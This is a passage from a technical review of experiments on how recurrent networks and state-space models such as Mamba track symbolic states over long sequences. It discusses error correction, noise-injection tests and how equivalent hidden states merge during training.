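| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | affine | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simple AUSSM | affine | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
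| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Linear RNN | affine | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Chung and colleagues report 300 for one-layer Simple AUSSM on parity, which is probably a mistake, since they also report a mean of 500 over the three seeds of the same setting.

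Both state-dependent models reached the longest tested length in every case with all three seeds. Three affine models also reached 1,000 on parity, which is weak evidence of error correction for the reasons given earlier. The two-layer Token-gated RNN's result is harder to dismiss because it reached 1,000 on S3, but it depended on the seed. The mean over the three seeds was 467 and the standard deviation 462, and the only lengths that fit these figures are 1,000, 200 and 200. The one-layer version varied less, with lengths of 500, 300 and 300.

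Reporting the best of 81 networks favours models whose results vary a lot, so the table probably understates the advantage of the state-dependent models. It also makes the affine figures hard to reproduce. Shakerinava and colleagues searched the same grid of settings and got 940 symbols for one-layer AUSSM on counting modulo 6, where Chung and colleagues got 200. For two-layer Negative Mamba on S3, Shakerinava and colleagues found no extrapolation, while Chung and colleagues got 200 symbols. Differences of a few hundred symbols between affine models therefore mean little, but both studies found the gap between affine and state-dependent models on S3.

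State dependence doesn't guarantee success either. A one-layer tanh network whose recurrent matrix had rank 2 never learned to count modulo 6. The number of states is also a poor predictor of how far a network extrapolates, for both tanh networks and affine models. Shakerinava and colleagues trained one-layer tanh networks that reached length 1,000 on counting modulo 24 but failed to extrapolate on a different group with only 18 states. The one-layer Token-gated RNN, an affine model, reached length 500 on A4, a group of 12 rearrangements of four objects, but only 300 on counting modulo 6.

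A smaller study, *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), averaged over five seeds instead of picking the best. It trained six models on sequences of 16 symbols and tested them on up to 64, a modest four times the training length. An ordinary recurrent network and a complex-valued one stayed above 96% accuracy on all three tasks. Mamba and three other models, one of them a transformer, fell to between 48% and 93% at 64 symbols, depending on the model and task.

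#### Affine models that last longer

Some affine networks do much better than those in the table. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) reports experiments on linear recurrent networks whose matrices reflect the hidden state, or nearly do. The update normally also adds an input-dependent vector, b(x) in the affine formula. Networks with this term learned sequences of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones, while networks of the same width without it tracked the state exactly for up to 512 symbols, even on S5, the 120 orderings of five objects.

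Switching off the added vector in the trained networks, without retraining, restored exact tracking in 18 of 20 networks of the smallest sufficient width. Those networks had evidently learned the right transitions, but the added vector disrupted them on long sequences.

These results are compatible with the theorem, because a network that only reflects its hidden state can't correct an error but also adds very little. The short horizons of many affine models therefore come partly from the errors that training leaves in the update, and a different design can reduce those errors.

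### How the spread grows

To see what happens to the hidden states before a network fails, Chung and colleagues tracked q(t), the ratio of spread to separation in readout space, over 200 rollouts of 1,500 steps. They used the best one-layer network of each kind on S3.

In Mamba and Mamba-3, q was already above 1/2 at the end of the training length. In Negative Mamba and the Token-gated RNN, it started below 1/2 and gradually rose past it before the max-passing length. In the tanh and State-gated networks, it stayed below 1/2 for all 1,500 steps. The revised version of the paper adds Gated DeltaProduct, a delta-rule model that makes two corrections to its memory per input and lets the memory decay. Its q also rose past 1/2 before its max-passing length of 400.

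The Mamba and Mamba-3 curves provide little evidence about drift, because neither model learned S3 with one layer. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that one layer of this type, which multiplies each hidden number by its own factor, can't track S3 at finite precision, however powerful the decoder. The models' groups were never narrow, so the ratio was high from the start, as one would expect from a network that hasn't learned the task. Chung and colleagues present this high ratio as one of two ways in which affine trackers fail, but these two networks never learned to track S3.

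The same proof applies to Negative Mamba, which also gives each hidden number its own factor. With one layer, it therefore has no exact S3 solution to approximate, and must have learned a method that works for about 100 symbols and then fails. The formula for the crossing time instead assumes an exact solution plus a small error at each step, so the Token-gated RNN and Gated DeltaProduct, whose updates mix the hidden numbers, are better cases for testing it.

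The Token-gated RNN also violates the formula's assumption of constant separation. Its separation grew along with its spread, so their ratio in latent space stayed fairly stable. This resembles the earlier parity tracker that multiplies its hidden number by 1.1, which can last a long time without correcting anything. In Negative Mamba, however, the factors have magnitudes below 1, which limits how far the spread can grow.

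The state-dependent networks gave the clearest result. Their hidden states stayed readable for 25 times the training length, and the ratio stayed low instead of climbing steadily as it did in the affine networks. However, each curve comes from a single network, selected because it had the greatest max-passing length.

### Spread in the directions that separate the states

Chung and colleagues also split the spread in these rollouts into a part inside the symbolic subspace, where it can cause one state to be mistaken for another, and a part outside it.

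In Negative Mamba and the Token-gated RNN, most of the spread lay outside the subspace early in the rollouts. Near the max-passing length, the spread inside the subspace overtook the spread outside it. In the tanh and State-gated networks, the spread outside was larger throughout. This pattern fits the theorem, under which an affine update can shrink errors outside the subspace but not inside it.

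In Gated DeltaProduct, however, the part inside the subspace was larger from the start and the network still stayed accurate for 400 symbols, so the shift is not a warning sign in every network.

The sampling error in the centroids, described earlier, may also cause part of the shift. This error is largest in the directions where the vectors vary most, so as the separation shrinks relative to the spread, the estimated subspace turns towards those directions and includes more of the spread. In Negative Mamba at step 100, the typical deviation inside the subspace was 3.6 times the smallest distance between centroids, so sampling error of about a quarter of the spread could account for most of that distance. The problem is smaller in the Token-gated RNN, where the ratio at step 500 was 1.4. Repeating the analysis with several thousand rollouts would show how much of the shift is real.

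#### A high ratio in a working network

At step 1,000, the ratio inside the subspace was 0.65 for the tanh network and 0.67 for the State-gated RNN. Both ratios exceed the nearest-centroid threshold of 1/2, but the networks still passed the accuracy test.

The design of the networks suggests an explanation. Each recurrent layer sits in a residual block, which adds the layer's input to its output. The vectors that reach the readout therefore also contain the latest input symbol, which varies among rollouts in the same state. A parity network with two hidden numbers shows how this can raise the ratio without causing errors. Let s be +1 for "even" and −1 for "odd", let n be 1.3 if the last input was 1 and −1.3 if it was 0, and let the hidden state be

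(s + n, n).

If both inputs are equally likely, n averages to zero in each state, so the centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They are 2 apart, and the symbolic subspace is the first axis. The spread along that axis is 1.3, which gives a ratio of 0.65. A nearest-centroid decoder makes mistakes because an "even" state after a 0 has −0.3 as its first number. But a readout that subtracts the second number from the first recovers s exactly.

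Spread inside the symbolic subspace isn't always harmful, because a trained readout can cancel it if the same variation also appears outside the subspace. A single value of the latent ratio therefore can't show that a network is close to failing. A rising ratio is more informative, because variation from the latest input shouldn't grow as the rollout gets longer.

### Crossing time and failure

To test whether the spread predicts failure more generally, Chung and colleagues examined the 113 affine networks that had completed their training on S3. In 107 of them, the smoothed ratio in readout space crossed 1/2, and the crossing time correlated strongly with the max-passing length (r = 0.87, with both on a logarithmic scale). The other six never crossed during their rollouts, which the theorem permits.

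Most networks stayed accurate for some time after their ratio crossed 1/2. The median ratio at the max-passing length was 0.97 in the revised paper and 0.91 in the original May 2026 version.

The next table shows how the correlation depends on the threshold and on the space in which the ratio is measured. The number of networks that crossed is in brackets.

| Threshold | Readout space | Latent space |
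|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 (113) | undefined (113) |
| 0.5 | 0.87 (107) | undefined (113) |
| 1 | 0.90 (98) | undefined (113) |
| 2 | 0.88 (98) | 0.77 (101) |
| 4 | 0.89 (83) | 0.93 (74) |

In readout space, any threshold from 0.5 to 4 gives nearly the same correlation. At 0.25 the correlation mostly disappears, probably because many networks were already above that level at step 60 and so share the same crossing time. In latent space, all 113 networks were already above every threshold up to 1 at step 60, so no correlation can be computed for those thresholds. The correlation returns at higher ones. The columns cover different sets of networks, because a higher threshold excludes more of the networks whose states stayed well apart.

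#### What the correlation can establish

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because its two quantities are closely related by definition. The max-passing length is the length beyond which the readout's scores stop identifying the right state, and the readout ratio measures how much the scores for different states overlap. Accuracy will fall at about the same time as the scores come to overlap, whatever causes the overlap.

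Even the ratio of about 1 at failure follows largely from geometry. If the deviations are normally distributed and equally wide in all six dimensions of the S3 readout, a vector crosses the border with a neighbouring centroid at distance M about 1% of the time when q is 1/2 and about 11% of the time when q is 0.97. The test for the max-passing length allows 10% errors, so a network is likely to fail it when q is near 1, whether or not its errors built up as the theorem describes.

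The correlation rules out the possibility that most networks failed because their groups moved together past the readout's borders. Because q doesn't register drift that all rollouts share, accuracy in those networks would have fallen while q was still low. That seems to have been rare on S3, where failure usually came with a loss of separation between the groups.

The max-passing length is also coarse. It can take only eleven values in these networks (60 and the multiples of 100 up to 1,000), and the first three span more than 40% of the logarithmic range. Networks that fail just beyond the training length score low on both measures, which raises the correlation even if the crossing time doesn't predict the order of the longer-lasting networks. Results are capped at 1,000, so a network with that score might have lasted much longer.

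The 113 networks are also not independent of one another, because they come from a few models, each trained many times with different settings. A model with both late crossings and long horizons adds many points that support the correlation, but together these amount to little more than one observation. Chung and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, calculated as if every network were separate evidence. Correlations within each model would be more convincing.

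A stronger test of the mechanism would be to predict when a network will fail. For example, a researcher could measure how fast the spread grows between steps 60 and 100, divide the remaining margin by that rate to estimate when accuracy will fail, and compare the estimate with the step at which it does, several hundred steps later. The estimate should be accurate for the networks that last longest if errors accumulate steadily, but not if the geometry changes suddenly outside the range seen in training.

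### Groups that stretch with position

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, found a kind of drift that q(t) would not detect. It tested whether training a network to predict where a sequence ends makes it perform worse on sequences longer than those in training. Language models usually learn where a sequence ends by predicting a special end marker. The study trained some networks with the marker and others without it, and compared their hidden states.

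The first task was to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 4, 6 or 8. The symbolic state is the list of brackets that are still open, so a depth limit of 4 gives 31 possible states. The networks were all single-layer LSTMs and closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. The test strings were about ten times as long. A network got credit for a closing bracket if it gave the correct type more than 80% of the total probability it assigned to closing brackets.

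| Maximum depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | With end marker | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

In both kinds of network, the hidden states formed groups that matched the open brackets. But in networks trained with the marker, the groups were stretched. The hidden state entered each group near one end early in a string and near the other end late in the string, so its place within the group recorded the position in the string. Newman and colleagues call these stretched groups length manifolds. Beyond the training length, the hidden states collected at the far ends or left the groups, and the network no longer moved correctly from one group to the next.

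A proposed explanation is that the networks count positions because this helps them predict when an end marker is likely. Networks trained without the marker also showed some stretching, though much less. The stretching in these networks may occur because closing brackets become more common towards the end of the training strings, so counting positions helps predict them too.

This movement depends on the step number, so at any given step it is roughly the same in all rollouts. Like other shared drift, it can leave q(t) low while the whole group moves out of the region where the network's transitions work. Newman and colleagues didn't calculate q(t). Their evidence is the difference in accuracy and plots of the two directions with the most variance, which together captured 62% to 68% of the variance.

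Networks trained with the end marker failed differently on a second task, which was to turn instructions such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. They got stuck in one group of hidden states as soon as the marker became the most likely output, even though the test prevented them from producing it. After training on outputs of at most 22 actions, they got 18% of the longer sequences right, compared with 61% for networks trained without the marker. Removing the marker did not consistently help with German-to-English translation, possibly because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

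The parity and S3 networks did not have to predict an end marker, so tracking position was less useful for their task. Measurements on them may therefore underestimate the shared drift in networks trained to produce text.

### States that are only partly visible

In all of the S3 experiments, the network's input includes every swap. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied tasks whose input includes some information about the state, and others in which some of the state changes are hidden.

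The first experiment used logs of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print part of the result. The model has to predict the next token of the log, so only the printed values test whether it has tracked the state. The models had about 280 million parameters and were trained on logs of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between prints. On logs of 128 commands with 16 between prints, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, an affine model, still predicted the printed values reliably with all five seeds, but a standard DeltaNet and a transformer did not.

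Only one of the successful model's 144 recurrent heads (parallel units, each with its own memory) tracked the state. It was the only head that consistently used the full reflections that S5 requires. When Siems and colleagues restricted that head to non-negative eigenvalues, accuracy dropped sharply, but restricting any other head in its layer made no difference.

Printed values also let an affine network correct errors. The theorem applies to inputs that leave every state unchanged. If an input instead reveals the complete state, the update can multiply the hidden state by zero and add the vector for the revealed state, which removes all earlier error. The network doesn't need a state-dependent update for this because the correction comes from the input. Long accurate runs on data with printed values are therefore weaker evidence about drift than equally long runs on S3.

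Hidden changes make the task harder. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, an observer can't know the new state and has to keep a probability for each possibility. When a later print rules some of them out, the observer must rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This requires dividing by a sum that depends on the current hidden state, which an affine update can't do.

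Siems and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three states and a repeated cycle of two inputs. One moves half of the probability of states 2 and 3 to state 1, and the other reveals that the true state is 2 or 3. Starting from equal probabilities for states 2 and 3, the numbers develop as follows:

| Completed cycles | Correct probabilities | Values in the affine network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
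| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |
| 10 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2,048, 1/2,048 |

The values keep the right proportions, so a decoder could rescale them at the end. But they halve in every cycle, so the separation between centroids shrinks exponentially. After about 150 cycles, the values are too small to store as 32-bit numbers, and a small constant error would outweigh them long before that.

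A more compact method stores the probability of each item being at each position in a list. A print that reveals one item can then set the matching entry back to 1. This keeps the numbers at a usable size if the program prints each item from time to time, but if it keeps printing the same one, the other entries can still halve each cycle.

These examples cover two natural ways of storing probabilities but don't prove that every affine network must fail. Siems and colleagues note that finite precision allows only finitely many sets of probabilities, so an ordinary automaton could in principle track them all, but with ten items and ten levels per probability, it would need 10⁸¹ states. A nonlinear network could avoid the decay by rescaling its values at every step, but the paper reports no experiment in which trained nonlinear networks learned to do this.

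## Tests that disturb the hidden state or change the update rule

In undisturbed runs on S3, the hidden states of the tanh and State-gated networks stayed in narrow groups for 1,500 steps. Either these networks correct their errors or they make so few that none build up, and we can't always tell which from undisturbed runs. For example, the affine and tanh parity trackers look equally good until something disturbs h. The affine tracker then keeps the error, while the tanh tracker removes it.

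Neuroscientists use the same test. According to *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, if the connections between cells restore a pattern of activity, the effect of a small disturbance fades unless it moves the network to another stable pattern. If the cells work independently, the effect lasts. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, applied the test to mice. Activity in part of the hypothalamus moved slowly along a line in the space of firing patterns, apparently following the intensity of an aggressive state. Recordings alone couldn't show whether the region sustained this activity or followed a signal from elsewhere. When the researchers used light to activate five cells at a time, changes along the line lasted and added up, while changes away from it died out. A line suits a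 quantity that varies continuously, but to track six discrete states robustly, a network needs small errors to die out in every direction that leads from one state to another.

### Adding noise to the hidden state

Chung and colleagues disturbed one-layer networks trained on S3, using the best network of each kind. They ran each network twice on 200 new sequences of 200 symbols. The two runs were identical up to step 20, when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the recurrent state of one run. Both runs then continued with the same inputs. In a network with 64 hidden numbers, the added error has a length of about 0.08. If e_t is the difference between the two hidden states at step t, the error ratio is

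‖e_t‖ / ‖e_20‖.

In an affine network, subtracting one run's update from the other's cancels the added vector b(x_t) and leaves

e_t = A(x_t) e_{t−1}.

The same equation describes two runs that are in different symbolic states at step 20 and then receive the same inputs. An error and a difference between states therefore grow or shrink by the same factor if they point in the same direction.

The table gives the median error ratio at each model's max-passing length, or at step 60 for the two models that never learned S3. The last column gives the median spread inside the symbolic subspace, divided by the smallest distance between centroids, at the same step in undisturbed runs.

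| Model | Step | Error ratio | Spread / separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 | 1.69 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 | 9.62 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 | 3.55 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 400,000,000,000 | 1.39 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 0.65 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.67 |

The tanh network shrank the error about 200,000-fold and the State-gated network about 26,000-fold, mostly within a few dozen steps. The error left in the tanh network is probably from rounding, since it is about as large as 32-bit arithmetic would produce. The largest ratio of final to initial error among the tanh network's 200 disturbed runs was 0.0000065, so every run ended in the same symbolic state as the matching undisturbed run.

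These ratios measure error across the whole hidden state, but only errors in the symbolic subspace can confuse states. For S3 that subspace has at most five dimensions, so with 64 hidden numbers it receives about 8% of the squared length of the noise. A network could therefore lower its ratio to about 0.28 by removing all the error outside the subspace and none inside it. Gated DeltaProduct's ratio fell only to 0.44, so it may have corrected no errors inside the subspace. The ratios of the tanh and State-gated networks fell far below 0.28, so those networks must have removed errors inside it.

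In the three Mamba variants, error decays steadily. Their ratios correspond to the error shrinking by about 3% per step in Mamba, 1% in Negative Mamba and 0.15% in Mamba-3. The same decay also shrinks real differences between states. In Negative Mamba, a typical difference at step 20 roughly halves by step 100, after which the network is no longer accurate.

Noise this small tests only how the update treats errors near the hidden states the network normally visits, not how large an error the network could tolerate. Chung and colleagues report that preliminary runs with other noise levels and injection steps gave the same split between affine and state-dependent models.

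### Growing errors in an accurate network

The Token-gated RNN has the worst error ratio in the table, but it stayed accurate on S3 up to length 500, longer than any other one-layer affine model. Its error grew by a factor of 400 billion over 480 steps, or about 5.7% per step. The network multiplies its hidden state by a fixed matrix and then multiplies each entry of the result by a gate between 0 and 1. The gates alone would shrink the distances between states, so the matrix has to stretch them again, which also stretches the errors.

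Three parity trackers show why such growth can be harmless. Suppose the two states are about 2 apart in each tracker when a researcher adds an error of 0.08. After 80 more steps, the values are as follows:

| Update | Error | Separation | Error / separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply by ±0.99 | 0.036 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| multiply by ±1.057 | 6.7 | 169 | 0.04 |
| tanh(3ah) | about 0 | 1.99 | about 0 |

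The error more than halves in the first tracker and grows 84-fold in the second, but in both it stays at 4% of the separation. Only the tanh tracker corrects any of the error. An error ratio that isn't divided by the change in separation can therefore make a decaying network look better than it is and a growing one look worse. In the trained networks, spread divided by separation fits the max-passing lengths better. The Token-gated RNN has the lowest value of the four affine models in the table, although it was measured at a much later step.

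Growth is harmless only if errors and separation grow at nearly the same rate. If the error grew by 5.7% per step and the separation by 5%, an error that started at 4% of the separation would reach 97% of it after 480 steps. The hidden state also cannot grow past the largest 32-bit number, the absolute limit described earlier. Starting near 1 and growing by 5.7% per step, it reaches that limit after about 1,600 steps.

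### The return-map gain

Another diagnostic, the return-map gain, measures the update itself instead of a long run. As mentioned earlier for parity, it is the factor by which a short return sequence multiplies errors in the symbolic subspace. Chung and colleagues, who named it, measure it as the size of the return map's largest eigenvalue on that subspace.

A gain below 1 means that errors shrink, but it doesn't establish whether the states stay apart. In a parity tracker that multiplies h by ±0.9, the input 1, 1 gives a gain of 0.81, and the two states are collapsing together. In the tanh parity tracker, the same input gives a gain of about 0.001, and the states stay where they are.

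A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by measuring how the same sequence changes the distance between the two states. This distance also shrinks to 0.81 of its previous value in the first tracker, but it doesn't change in the tanh tracker. The comparison also helps interpret gains above 1. In the tracker that multiplies by ±1.057, the error and the distance both grow by a factor of about 1.12, so the growing error doesn't threaten the decoder. In a state-dependent network, a researcher would have to repeat the measurement at every centroid, because the update could correct errors around five of the six S3 states but not around the sixth.

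### Replacing the activation function

The models in the noise test differ in many ways besides state dependence. To isolate the effect of the nonlinearity, Chung and colleagues trained one-layer networks on S3 with the update

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

and changed only φ. For max and min, they compared the recurrent part with the input part instead of adding them. One of the operations, GroupSort, comes from Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, who designed it for networks whose output must not change faster than their input.

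| Operation φ | Effect | Max-passing length |
|---|---|---|
| none (affine) | leaves the vector unchanged | – |
| LayerNorm | subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation | – |
| sphere projection | divides the vector by its length | – |
| tanh | squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1 | 1,000 |
| ReLU | replaces negative numbers with 0 | 1,000 |
| max | keeps the larger of the recurrent and input parts in each position | 1,000 |
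| min | keeps the smaller of the two | 1,000 |
| GroupSort | sorts the numbers within each pair | 1,000 |

A dash again means that no network completed training, so the three failures are failures to learn the task, not cases of a trained network later losing the state.

The comparison is also uneven because the affine and tanh entries are each the best of 81 networks, while each of the other operations had one combination of settings and three random seeds. The successes of ReLU, max, min and GroupSort are more convincing because they took so few attempts. LayerNorm and sphere projection might have worked with another learning rate, so their failures are weaker evidence.

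The affine baseline has a more basic limitation, which is that its matrix W_h is constant. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that a linear recurrent network can track states only if its matrix depends on the input. Two-symbol sequences show why. Let D be the readout's score for the identity minus its score for (12). With a constant matrix, each input's contribution to D does not depend on the other input. The sum of D over "identity, identity" and "(12), (12)" must therefore equal its sum over "identity, (12)" and "(12), identity". But D should be positive for the first two sequences, which lead to the identity, and negative for the last two, which lead to (12), so the sums cannot be equal if the readout is correct.

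The baseline therefore fails no matter how small its errors are, so its failure is not evidence for or against error correction. The Token-gated RNN is a fairer affine comparison because its multipliers depend on the input.

The same obstacle may have limited the two normalizations. They divide the final vector by a positive number, which can't change the sign of D in a network that adds nothing afterwards. The networks of Chung and colleagues do add the layer's input to its output, which provides a way around the obstacle, but it may be hard to learn. The experiment does establish that five quite different nonlinear operations are each enough for long, accurate runs on S3.

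### What the slopes explain

Chung and colleagues explain the results through the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in one hidden state affects the next. Here it is the matrix of slopes of φ multiplied by W_h. For tanh, φ scales the error in each position by 1 − h², where h is the new value there, so errors almost vanish in positions where h is close to −1 or 1. For ReLU the factor is 1 or 0. For max and min it is 1 where the recurrent part is selected and 0 where the input part is selected, which erases the error in that position. Because all these factors depend on the hidden state, the update can shrink errors near each reference without pulling the references together.

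GroupSort only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of an error, as Anil and colleagues point out. Any shrinking has to come from W_h. But if W_h shrank every direction, two runs in different symbolic states would converge whenever they received the same inputs, because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors. To correct errors, W_h therefore has to stretch some directions and shrink others, and the sorting has to move errors into the directions that shrink. This is possible because the rearrangement differs from one part of hidden space to another. Chung and colleagues report no noise test for the GroupSort network, so its long accurate runs could come from correcting errors or from making very few.

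For LayerNorm, the slopes form the matrix

(1/σ)(I − 11ᵀ/d − p̃p̃ᵀ/d),

where d is the number of hidden numbers, σ their standard deviation before normalization, 1 a vector of ones, and p̃ the normalized vector. The matrix removes errors in two directions, an equal shift of all numbers and the direction of p̃ itself, and multiplies errors in all other directions by 1/σ. With 64 hidden numbers, it treats 62 directions alike. Sphere projection removes only the direction of the hidden vector. Chung and colleagues argue that a typical direction in the symbolic subspace barely overlaps with the removed ones, so that both operations act there much like affine maps. They call this "an intuition rather than a formal lemma".

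Parity shows why this intuition can't be a general rule. If the references are the single numbers 1 and −1, dividing h by its length turns 0.9 back into 1 and corrects every error that doesn't cross 0, because the division removes error along the same direction that separates the states. The intuition is more plausible for six states on a circle, where an error can move the hidden vector around the circle towards a neighbouring state, and dividing by the length doesn't change the angle. A matrix can turn vectors towards the direction it stretches most, but without an added vector this creates at most two stable points, on opposite sides of the circle.

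### Removing the added vector

Ebrahimi and Memisevic instead removed the added vector from the update, which leaves h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1}. In this form, multiplying the hidden state by a constant at one step and dividing by it later changes only the rounding. They could therefore rescale the hidden state after training to keep its numbers in range, although they had not done so during training. Rescaling would also remove the absolute limit on growth described above. The Token-gated RNN may come close to this form late in a run. If its hidden numbers approach a trillion, neighbouring 32-bit values are more than 60,000 apart, and an added vector of ordinary size is lost to rounding.

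The models were trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols and tested on sequences of 500. One model rotates pairs of hidden numbers by angles that depend on the input. Without an added vector in its update rule, it was perfect at addition modulo 2, 3, 5 and 10. With one, its accuracy fell to about chance. Models with unrestricted matrices did equally well with or without the vector, so it isn't harmful in every design.

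In *The Automaton Underneath*, some networks began training from an exact solution, built by hand from reflections, with the added vector set to zero. Training made the vector grow, and accuracy at step 512 fell from 100% to 50% on parity and 23% on S5, both close to chance. Setting the vector back to zero restored perfect tracking, and networks trained without it never lost the solution. The paper suggests that the vector grows because the training objective rewards higher readout scores, and the vector is the only part of the update that can raise them, since reflections can't lengthen the hidden state. All 49 networks that had learned the training sequences stayed accurate at the training length after the vector was removed, contrary to the study's prediction.

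Counting modulo 3 is an exception, with a median accuracy near chance at step 512 even without the vector. One step of this task is a rotation by 120°, which takes two reflections whose axes are exactly 60° apart, and any error in the learned angle adds up over the steps. Parity needs only one reflection, and applying it twice returns every vector to its starting point whatever axis the network has learned. This difference can be only part of the explanation, because the networks also tracked A5, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, although each of its inputs takes several reflections with learned angles. The study doesn't explain why those angles stayed accurate enough while the one for counting modulo 3 did not.

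## Training experiments on how states form and stay apart

Most of the measurements so far come from networks that had finished training, so they can't show how the groups of hidden states formed. Some researchers have tracked the hidden states while a network learned, and others have changed the training to keep the states apart for longer.

### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe tracked their parity network throughout training. The network had ReLU units and learned from sequences of up to ten symbols. They started from very small random weights and used gradient descent without noise or any penalty on the weights. The training objective did not reward compact groups or correct answers on longer sequences.

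After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton. They treated the hidden vector at the end of each training sequence as a state, and counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of the vectors. There were few states at first, because small weights send all sequences to nearly the same place. The number then grew until the states formed a complete tree, which starts at the initial hidden vector and splits in two at every symbol. Such a network has memorized an answer for each training sequence, and an eleventh symbol takes it to a hidden vector outside the tree.

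Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to a state that already existed, and the error on longer sequences dropped suddenly at all tested lengths. The drop makes sense because even a sequence of 10,000 symbols then visited only states that the training sequences also visited. The average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so the merging wasn't a side effect of all the vectors moving closer together.

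#### Why equivalent states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a model of two nearby hidden vectors, such as those after 11 and 00, which both stand for "even". Let d be the distance between the vectors and s the slope of the output along the line between them, so that the two outputs differ by s·d. If the correct outputs are the same, training has to bring s·d to zero, which it can do by shrinking d or s. Gradient descent shrinks both at once, and in their equations the quantity

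A = d² − c·s²

stays constant while it does. Here c is the number of continuations of the two sequences in the training data, multiplied by the speed at which the hidden vectors learn relative to the outputs. With several continuations, s² is an average over them.

If A is negative, d reaches zero while s does not, and the states merge. If A is positive, s reaches zero first. The vectors stay √A apart, and the output no longer depends on the difference between them. If the correct outputs differ by Δ, the vectors can't merge, and their final distance is given by

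d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + cΔ²).

Two examples with c = 1 show how much the starting distance matters:

| Starting distance | Starting slope | A | Final distance if the correct outputs agree | Final distance if they differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.03 |

In the first row, two vectors that start 0.1 apart either merge or end up almost ten times as far apart, depending only on whether they must produce the same outputs. Reducing the training error can therefore draw the vectors within each group together while moving the groups apart.

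A merger has two conditions. The sequences must require the same output now and after every continuation in the data, and A must be negative. Van Rossem and Saxe rewrite the second condition roughly as

C < N · G^(n−m).

N is the number of continuations, m the length of the shorter of the two sequences, n the length of the shortest continuation, and C an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained update shrinks distances. More data and smaller starting weights make mergers easier. Longer sequences also merge more easily, because the untrained update has brought their vectors closer together.

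In the parity data, each additional symbol also roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within the limit of ten. But the starting weights in this experiment shrink distances to about a tenth per step, so the right-hand side still grows about fivefold with each symbol.

#### How well the theory fits

The network merged 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors, and in every pair the two sequences required the same output after any continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% at a boundary in these settings. The networks with 50% accuracy kept the whole tree, while those with 100% accuracy learned a finite automaton, so two parity networks with no training error can have completely different hidden geometry.

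As the condition predicts, vectors for short sequences often stayed separate. Some pairs of longer sequences also failed to merge, possibly because they never came close together during training. The final automaton had far more than two states, although minimization reduced it to two. These redundant states could explain why Muškardin and colleagues found multiple clusters per state. Once every transition leads to an existing state, training does not require the remaining states to merge.

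The model also suggests that the tree appears first because the network applies the same weights more times to a longer sequence. A change in the weights therefore tends to move the hidden vector after a long sequence faster than the one after a short sequence, so two equivalent vectors can move apart before they merge. In the trained network, this was more common when the two sequences differed more in length. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar patterns with tanh units and on random automata with up to seven states.

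The theory considers one pair at a time and treats hidden vectors as free to move independently, although in a real network they all depend on the same weights. Van Rossem and Saxe also go too far in arguing that a finite learned automaton must be correct at every length if the data include all sequences up to the number of states in the task's automaton. An automaton that tracks parity for five symbols and then always outputs "even" is finite and correct on every sequence of up to five symbols, but it is wrong on longer sequences with odd parity.

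Two automata with k and n states must be equivalent if they agree on all sequences of up to k + n − 2 symbols, so redundant states increase the data needed to guarantee equivalence. The network's accuracy on 10,000 symbols is better evidence that it learned parity. It is also evidence that the merged vectors stay together. Merging alone doesn't establish this, because vectors less than 1% of a standard deviation apart are still different, and an update that stretches distances could separate them again.

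### Rounding the state and learning the centroids

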